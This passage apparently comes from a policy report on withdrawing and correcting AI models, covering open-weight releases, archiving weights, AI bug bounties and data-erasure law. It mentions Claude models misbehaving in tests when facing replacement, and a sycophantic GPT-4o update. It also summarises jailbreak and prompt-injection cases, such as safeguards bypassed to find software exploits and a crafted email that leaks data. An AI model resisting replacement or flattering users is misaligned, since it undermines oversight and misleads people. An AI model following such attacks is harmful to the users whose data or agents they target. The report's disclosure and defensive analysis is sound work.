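On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in October. Anthropic could cut off and restore customers' access because it hosted both models.

The episode shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly and restored later, but we can't tell whether the withdrawal made anybody safer. It wasn't a trial of a repair, and nobody can observe what people would have done with the models in those 19 days. Customers also kept whatever the models had already written, including any text they might use to train other models. A business that relied on Fable 5 had to find a substitute at short notice, which is a good reason to test a second model in advance.

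Open-weight models can't be switched off in this way. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats the release of weights as irreversible. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws.

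Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. By the time they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Some of those may have been repeat downloads by the same people, but OpenAI could not have tracked down all the copies. If the flattering version of GPT-4o had been released with open weights, OpenAI could have apologised and published a better version, but people who preferred the flattering one could have kept using it.

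Developers may keep little control over a model's weights even when they restrict access, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them publicly as a file-sharing download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. The approval process was ordinary access control, and it worked only until one person with a copy passed it on. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so developers have so far lost control of weights mainly because people shared them, with or without permission.

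The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a harder case, because the reason to withdraw it emerged long after its release. The company Runway published the weights in October 2022. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The observatory recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

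LAION took the list offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, and Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face around the same time. Cleaning the list did not change weights already trained on the old one, and other people re-uploaded their copies of the model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. Nobody can tell from this case how much the removals reduced such misuse, because they affected only the downloads that websites control. They may still have deterred some people, and Runway itself stopped supplying new copies.

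Withdrawing a hosted model can also lose much of its effect if an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears soon afterwards. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the gap on benchmark scores was about three months, though overall scores are only a rough guide to any one ability. A few months may be enough to warn likely targets or repair a vulnerable system, but a government that orders a withdrawal should plan how to use that time.

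Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so the most useful checks come before it. Bengio et al. and Casper et al. discuss staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and watches for problems while it can still stop. Developers can also test how harmful others could make a model by modifying its weights. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This kind of test is more informative than testing the model's refusals, because people who download the weights can train the refusals away. However, it may underestimate the risk, because attackers may later have better methods or more data than the testers did.

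### Keeping retired weights

Rolling back a model requires its old weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It noted that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that the models might have morally relevant interests. In some tests, Claude models had also misbehaved when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that making retirement less final would reduce that risk.

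Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running a model for the public is expensive, because each extra model needs its own share of computers and staff. Anthropic promised to keep the weights, but not to keep every model available. A customer whose product depends on a retired Claude model may therefore have no way to use that model.

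A developer that wants to be able to roll back a model has to archive more than its weights. The archive should include the prompt, filters, sampling settings and serving software used at the time, or at least an exact record of them, because they also affect the model's answers. Old filters may not block newer jailbreaks, so the developer may have to restore the old weights behind current safeguards and test that combination as if it were new.

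Preserving old models carries risks. Somebody has to guard every archived copy against theft for as long as the archive lasts. If the shop's customer asks it to erase her data and the shop retrains its chatbot without her chats, an archived copy of the old model may still contain her address. The shop would then have to choose between fully honouring her request and keeping the old model available for a rollback.

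An archive would also make incident reports more informative. If a developer keeps the faulty version, its training data and the separate adjustments that went into it, investigators can later measure the fault in ways nobody thought of at the time. They can also retrain the model with one adjustment left out. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, this could test whether the thumbs-up signal made the model sycophantic or whether several changes together did.

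## Surveys of vulnerability disclosure and bug bounty programmes

Outsiders often notice faults that a company has missed. Users complained about Claude before Anthropic had traced the faults in how it served the model, and a school district kept counting Waymo's illegal passes of school buses after the company had announced a fix. The software industry has an established process for handling such reports.

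Suppose a company sells the shop's order system to many other shops. A researcher discovers that she can read other customers' orders by changing the order number in a web address. The routine usually goes like this:

1. She reports the flaw privately, with the exact steps that trigger it.
2. An engineer repeats the steps and sees the same result.
3. The engineer scores the severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need, and what they can read, alter or disable into a number from 0 to 10. This flaw scores 6.5 under version 3.1, because anyone with an account can exploit it over the internet but can only read orders.
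4. Programmers add the missing account check and try the researcher's steps again.
5. The company publishes the flaw under a CVE identifier, so that each shop can check whether its version is affected.
6. If the company runs a bug bounty, it pays the researcher.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI published in October 2026 for flaws that AI finds in other people's software. The plan lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. In November, OpenAI raised the rewards for flaws in its own software. An exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Better reports earn more, partly because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug.

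Handling a vulnerability report depends on reproducing the flaw. An engineer follows the reported steps to confirm that the flaw exists, then repeats them after the fix to confirm that it is gone. Both tests provide weaker evidence for a model that may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### What 264 AI companies publish

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the broadest survey of how AI companies treat reports of flaws. It covers 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, identified from product lists from the research firm Gartner. The survey found no public way to report a flaw for 96 companies (36%) and collected policy documents from the other 168. About 40% of the 264 pay for valid reports, 16% accept reports without paying, and 8% give only a contact address.

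Only 48 companies (18%) mention AI flaws. Companies that supply models are the most likely to do so, at 48%. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to offer researchers some legal protection (67%, compared with 18% of other policies) and to commit to a response time (65%, compared with 31%). Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for ordinary flaws, nine pay more at a similar severity, and four pay less.

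Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies list each type of flaw as eligible or ineligible. The table shows some of the types.

| Type of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
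| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a confident false answer) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies are most willing to accept a flaw as eligible when they define it by the security goal it violates, such as keeping customers' data separate. Flaws of this kind were eligible in 91% of mentions. The other percentages come from small numbers of policies. For example, if one of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks began to accept them, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 36%.

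The survey sorts the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports about AI and explain their terms. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight send such reports to a separate, unpaid channel.
- **Silent (115 companies, 44%).** They accept reports of flaws, but their policies do not address AI.
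- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%).** Most of these have no reporting channel at all, and seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 public incidents and 260 academic articles. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about such content. Academic research is closer to the policies, since both concentrate on technical attacks, but companies were slow to respond to it. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company listed such attacks as eligible until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

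These comparisons are rough. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, which tend to cover visible harms, and a company may have accepted AI flaws under its general terms long before it mentioned them. At least one date also looks doubtful, because the survey lists the software company Asana as accepting "prompt injection" in 2020, about two years before the term came into use.

### Why companies turn reports away

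The most common reason for excluding an AI flaw, given by eight companies, is that it has too little demonstrable impact. Seven regard the behaviour as normal for a model, five say researchers can't reproduce it reliably, four accept the risk as low, and two say they can't patch it.

Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a full fix may be infeasible. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* state more generally that a security loophole needs a fix, whereas risks of abuse are often "inherent to product features", which need protection against large-scale misuse. When Google (2023) first published criteria for AI reports, it also excluded harmful uses already possible with other tools.

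Some of these exclusions are sensible, since a company gains little by paying everyone who gets a chatbot to swear. But the argument about the user's own session fails when the user wants instructions for a weapon, because the victims are other people. Flaws that are hard to fix are still worth hearing about. If the shop learned that customers could talk its chatbot into granting refunds, it could switch off the refund tool even if nobody knew how to correct the weights.

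Piao and colleagues see two views of AI security behind these policies. One is that only the violated security goal matters. If an attack leaks a customer's address, the company should pay for the report whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. People who hold this view can say that the main change is in how much harm the public expects companies to prevent, since nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. Piao and colleagues count the 82% of companies without AI-specific terms as apparent support, but this is weak evidence because many may not have considered the question.

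The other view is that AI flaws are special because they come from rules that a model inferred from data and that engineers can't correct directly. OpenAI gave this reason for excluding model safety issues from its security bounty, writing that they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Companies that send AI reports to a separate address seem to agree.

The two views are more compatible than they look, because they matter at different stages of the routine. Knowing which goal was violated is usually enough for a company to decide whether to accept a report and how much to pay. The mechanism determines what the company can do next. If the shop's chatbot reveals a neighbour's order because a program skipped an account check, a programmer can add the check. If the chatbot reveals an address that it memorised during training, the developer can retrain it or filter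 its answers, and must then test how often the address still appears.

### How many failed attacks show that a fix works?

Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that makes the shop's chatbot reveal its private discount codes. The developer fine-tunes the model, and testers then try the prompt 100 times without success. If the attack still works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out values of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest success rate they can't rule out:

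p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 300 failures, the limit falls to about 1%. Even at 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though the provider of a hosted model may notice the attempts and block the account.

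The attack's success rate before the fix also matters. If it used to work half the time, five attempts in a row would all fail on an unrepaired model only 3% of the time, so testers can quickly tell that something has changed. If it used to work 2% of the time, 100 attempts in a row would all fail on an unrepaired model 13% of the time, so a developer who did nothing would have a fair chance of passing the test.

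Rewording is a further problem, because 300 failures of one prompt are little evidence that other wordings will fail. If testers pick 30 rewordings at random and all of them fail, about 10% of possible rewordings could still work, however many times the testers repeat each one. With the order system, a programmer can read the new account check and see that it covers every order number. A developer closing a report about a model could instead publish how many rewordings and repetitions it tried and the highest success rate those tests can't rule out.

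### Bounties redesigned for models

Some companies have adapted their bounties to models. Anthropic has offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. An early programme offered up to $15,000 for breaking safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. A group of 183 outside testers found no universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's forbidden questions.

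A public challenge in February 2025 had a different result. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with one that was borderline universal. The other two teams used several jailbreaks to pass them all. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of new safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

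A fixed list of questions defines success in advance, which avoids many arguments about impact. Running the bounty before release also gives the developer time to retrain its classifiers before customers depend on them. But if a bounty rewards breadth, it may undervalue a narrow jailbreak that gets the model to answer one very dangerous question.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders may never learn what they find. OpenAI also updates the programme's scope to include the newest model and removed GPT-5.5 on 27 July, although a jailbreak of an older model remains dangerous while people can still use it.

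OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers other risks, including prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. Such an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in March. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "discrete remediation steps". The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, far below the maximum for ordinary security flaws.

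The 50% rule makes reports easy to check, since an attack that meets it will rarely fail five times in a row. However, it excludes attacks that fail often but take almost no effort to repeat. If an attacker emails 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, an injection that works 2% of the time will hijack about 200 agents. The requirement for discrete steps also relies on the same assumption as patching, that somebody can correct one fault on its own.

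Google launched a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, it had already paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI products over about two years, and its engineers admitted that the scope had not always been clear. The programme concentrates on attacks that make a product leak data or act against its user. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and other content problems through the feedback buttons in its products.

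Microsoft made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other company in Piao's survey, most of them to its rewards. It also publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. One category covers inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". This wording suits engineers who need to reproduce a flaw, but it fits poorly with attacks that succeed only some of the time.

### Scoring a jailbreak

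The US government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 began with a flaw report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's own judgement of a report that helped take two of its products off the market for 19 days, though the company worked with Amazon and the government on the review.

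Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Testers would need about 300 consecutive failed attacks to support a figure like that. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and its success against one technique does not show how well it would block others.

Governments and developers had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of four scores: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily attackers can find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stays at CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

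A jailbreak's score can therefore fall without any fix. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging program. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same output would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects it. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but officials who see a score fall would need to know whether the developer improved its safeguards or other tools gained the same ability.

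The draft also treats flaws that are hard to fix more sensibly than many bounty policies do. Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's level if it has no near-term fix, whereas some companies refuse reports of flaws because they are hard to fix. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

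### Flaws shared by many products

CVE identifiers can already cover AI products. Under the programme's rules, the organisations that assign them must not refuse a flaw only because it involves AI or a cloud service. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email make the assistant leak data. The flaw suited the CVE system well because it affected a named product, violated an ordinary security goal, and had a fix that Microsoft could install on its own servers.

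Identifiers work less well for a jailbreak of the weights. For a flaw in the order system, a shop can look up the affected version numbers. But thousands of people may have fine-tuned an open-weight model, and each round of fine-tuning may have weakened the jailbreak, strengthened it or left it unchanged. Publishing an identifier could warn them all, but each would have to run the attack to find out whether their copy is vulnerable.

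The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates vulnerability reports that affect several companies. It has published notes on AI weaknesses that no single company could have fixed for everyone. In March 2020, it warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the method that sets most models' weights, are generally vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. In April 2025, it described two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

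Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want a standard flaw report that gives the system and its version, the steps to reproduce the behaviour, and the people it could harm. They use the word "flaw" so that reports can also cover problems such as bias, which security programmes often exclude. They also ask companies to accept a wide range of reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Finally, they propose a central body that would pass each report to every company the flaw may affect.

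The details in such a report can prevent disputes. Kovacs reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information. Researchers can easily mistake which model replied, because Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5's classifiers block to Opus 4.8, although it notifies the user.

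Transferable flaws are the best argument for a central body to coordinate disclosure. Developers train models on similar data with similar methods, so a jailbreak found on one often works on others. When ordinary programs share a flaw, it is usually because they contain the same component, and their makers can check a list of components. Separately trained models have no shared component to look up, so each developer must try the attack. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but publishing the prompt lets attackers use it on any vulnerable model not yet protected. A central body could privately give all the companies the same deadline for a fix, but it couldn't make them meet it, and it couldn't update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

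When someone reports a jailbreak to a company that builds on another firm's model, the cause may be in the company's own system prompt or in the model developer's weights. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the developer or tell researchers which models they use and where to report flaws in them.

0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, already does some cross-vendor work by testing new models against attacks that worked on earlier ones. It reported that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the Amazon report made headlines. Developers could use a collection of these attacks as a regression test, although a model may learn to resist the old prompts and still fail on new ones.

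### Policies and practice

A company's published policy doesn't reliably show how it handles reports. The coding company Cursor had no AI terms in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code on users' machines. Ten companies in Piao's survey ran private programmes whose terms outsiders can't read. The survey also stops in August 2025, when OpenAI still directed reports about model safety to an unpaid channel.

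Reporting flaws may be frustrating even under a generous policy. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Even so, the developers he describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* listen but dispute the severity of flaws, set their own timetable for improving safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. That is one organisation's experience, but few outsiders have dealt with so many developers.

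FAR.AI has also measured how much it costs to jailbreak different models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Piao and colleagues had placed Google, which makes Gemini, among the nine companies that most actively support AI reports, so a good reporting policy evidently does not guarantee strong safeguards.

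The number of rewards is also hard to interpret. By March 2026, OpenAI had paid for 409 security vulnerabilities in just under three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A high count could mean that the products had many flaws, that the bounty attracted skilled researchers, or both. Companies could publish more useful figures, such as the share of reports they confirm, the time they take to respond, and how often attacks marked as fixed still work on current models.

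## Legal texts and rulings on deleting data from models

In many countries, a company must honour a valid request to erase someone's personal data. How far that duty extends to a trained model depends on how lawyers classify the model. If the weights count as a store of records, the company must remove that person's record from them. If they count as a copy of the works used in training, the owners of those works can object to anyone keeping or distributing the weights. If the model counts as a product made from data the company had no right to use, a regulator can take it away without examining what it contains.

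### Erasure and correction in EU privacy law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. They can use it if, for example, an organisation no longer needs their data, they withdraw the consent it relied on, or it handled the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 16 adds a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

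In *Forget Me Not* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad point out that legislators wrote privacy laws with databases in mind, where a clerk can delete a row or correct an address. Article 17 of the GDPR allows for cost and available technology only when an organisation has published the data and must tell others about the erasure request. It makes no such allowance for the erasure itself, so a developer who argues that retraining is too expensive has little support in the text.

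Correcting personal data in a model can be even harder than erasing it. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers that mentioned the person's name, which would also have hidden everything else about them. The model may never have learned any date for this person and may have produced a likely one instead, in which case there was no wrong entry to overwrite.

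### Whether weights are personal data

These rights apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them. In the commissioner's view, a token or a weight doesn't point to anyone, unlike an IP address, which can count as personal data because it points to one person once somebody has the matching records. The commissioner accepted that attackers can sometimes extract training data, but thought this usually takes disproportionate effort.

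On this view, a customer can demand that a shop's chatbot stop giving out her address and that her stored chats be erased, but she can't demand a change to the model's weights. Unlawful training would still be a violation, but it wouldn't by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejected the general claim five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of the Irish regulator, concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. To count as anonymous, a model must present an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal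 data about the people in the training set and that queries could produce such data, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB agrees with Hamburg that models usually hold no records that anyone could isolate, but it considers what can be extracted from the whole model, while Hamburg looks at the individual parts. The evidence on memorised books favours the EDPB, since a model can reproduce text from *1984* even though no single weight contains a sentence of it. Hamburg's point about the effort extraction takes is stronger, but that effort varies from model to model, which is a reason for testing each one.

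The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Suppose the shop fine-tuned its chatbot on chats from 20,000 customers, and tests suggest that a stranger could extract at most 0.1% of their addresses. The risk to each customer is very small, but the stranger might still extract as many as 20 addresses. Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that model is anonymous. Some models cannot count as anonymous whatever the tests show, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice.

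The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model after unlawful training. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| After the unlawful training | The EDPB's advice |
|---|---|
| The same company uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is unlawful too |
| Another company uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators ask whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it |
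| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect its use |

The shop is in the second situation if it buys a model. It would have to check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach, and check more thoroughly if its own use of the model is riskier. The third situation gives developers a good reason to invest in unlearning, because a breach in training would not affect the later use of a model that had become anonymous. Developers would have to prove that the model was anonymous, though, and existing tests are poor at confirming that information has been removed. If milder measures are not enough, the EDPB says regulators can order a company to erase the whole training set or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate.

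Later court decisions have not settled the disagreement. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, but that case was about permission to train. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data need not be personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. If courts apply the same reasoning to a model's weights, the same model could be personal data for the developer that holds the training set and anonymous for a shop that can only send it prompts.

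### US orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has mostly avoided the question of what weights contain. Its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, is an example. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had left, the face embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a face) of users who had not expressly agreed to them, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

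The FTC had used the remedy once before and has used it several times since.

| Company | Data at issue | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profile data gathered through an app | Algorithms and equations that originated from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos | Face recognition models and algorithms |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Data collected from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms developed with it |
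| Ring, 2023 | Videos from customers' home cameras that staff had reviewed unlawfully | Models and algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face images of shoppers | Models and algorithms derived from them, including those held by third parties |

Destroying a whole model avoids the technical problem of unlearning. The company only has to delete a file, so nobody has to find one child's data among the weights or test whether it is gone. The FTC also doesn't need to show that the model could reproduce a photo, because its complaint is that the company gained a model from data it should not have used.

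Several of the orders cover anything developed "in whole or in part" from the data. That wording seems to include a model that the company made by fine-tuning one it was ordered to delete, since the data helped set the starting weights. It less clearly covers a new model trained on text that the deleted model generated, because the data influenced the new model only indirectly, although experiments on subliminal learning suggest that traits can pass on in this way. An order could remove the doubt by naming fine-tuned copies, merged models and saved outputs. Compliance is also hard to check. Everalbum had to swear that it had deleted the models, and the company, by then called Paravision, said that its newest model used no Ever users' data. Outsiders could not have confirmed that by inspecting the weights.

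The remedy is much blunter when only a small part of the data is unlawful. Everalbum's users supplied material that mattered a great deal to its product, so destroying the product was arguably fair. Suppose instead that 12 of the 120,000 chats used to fine-tune the shop's chatbot came from a customer who had never agreed to it. If the shop trained a small additional set of weights on the chats, it can easily delete those weights and train new ones without her chats. But if the developer used her chats in its first large training run, the same order would destroy a model that millions of people use, even though her chats were a far smaller fraction of its data.

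None of the five cases involved a large language model, and none produced a contested ruling on whether the remedy was proportionate. Four of the companies settled, and the fifth, Cambridge Analytica, was bankrupt and did not defend itself. Hutson and colleagues propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser breaches and destruction of the model for serious ones. This is sensible, but someone must then judge whether the unlearning worked, which is unnecessary when the model is destroyed. Unlearning also lets the company keep whatever general skill the model gained from the data.

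### Whether weights contain copies

In a German copyright case, the Munich Regional Court had to decide whether OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had been trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT gave out lyrics in reply to prompts as simple as a request for the refrain. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data within the model. The court rejected this argument in November 2025. It found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and did not decide how memorisation works in detail.

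The Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI could not rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. The court thought the exception covers copying to assemble training data, but not training the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells. A filter on ChatGPT's answers could stop the reproduction, but the lyrics would still be stored in the weights. To end the storage in Germany, OpenAI would have to retrain the models, remove the lyrics by some other method, or perhaps keep the weights on servers outside the country. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno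 AI* (2026).

In July 2026 GEMA won a second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* appeared. The second win adds less support than it might seem to, because the same chamber decided both cases.

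The JPEG comparison is a fair answer to the objection that a model holds only numbers, since an image file also holds only numbers. But it is a poor guide to compliance, because deleting one JPEG leaves other images intact, while the weights that reproduce "Forever Young" also help produce other songs.

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because the training took place outside the UK. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK, because making the weights there would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI* (2025) recounts her holding that an infringing copy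 must be a copy, and the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy".

The two courts disagree less than those sentences suggest. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion was a copy or stored copies, so the judge did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's. Both findings could be right about the facts, since measurements show that models memorise some works almost completely and most works hardly at all. The law might not differ much either, because an English judge could follow the reasoning in Getty and still accept that an imported model stores a copy if a claimant proved that it could reproduce a whole song on request.

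The judge let Getty appeal because the point was "both novel and important" and might affect other intangible articles such as software, as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Getty was due to argue the case before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty's reading prevails, a model could infringe because of how its developer made it, even if it can't reproduce any picture, and unlearning would be no defence. That reading is close to the FTC's approach.

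Such a win might also have less effect than it seems. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that people in the UK download the weights of one version of Stable Diffusion but use the web version on servers abroad. The web version would presumably not infringe, because nobody imports its weights. A developer could then avoid liability by hosting the model overseas, without changing it.

The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon either. In November 2026, one of its advisers considered a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over the chatbot Gemini (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He still discussed those questions and concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, but he called some of his views provisional. The questions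 he thought the Court should answer concern articles that Gemini fetches from the web while it composes a reply. Google can comply with a ruling on fetching much more easily than with one on training, because it can stop fetching an article without changing any weights.

### Unlearning as a way to comply

A court can order a company to stop storing lyrics in a model without knowing how the company could comply. A legal duty therefore doesn't show that compliance is possible, and regulators have to ask engineers whether it is. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, brought regulators and engineers together in July 2025. Gray and Smith (2025) report in *Technologist Roundtable* that the experts agreed developers were not yet routinely retraining models or changing their weights to remove information. Most were using filters.

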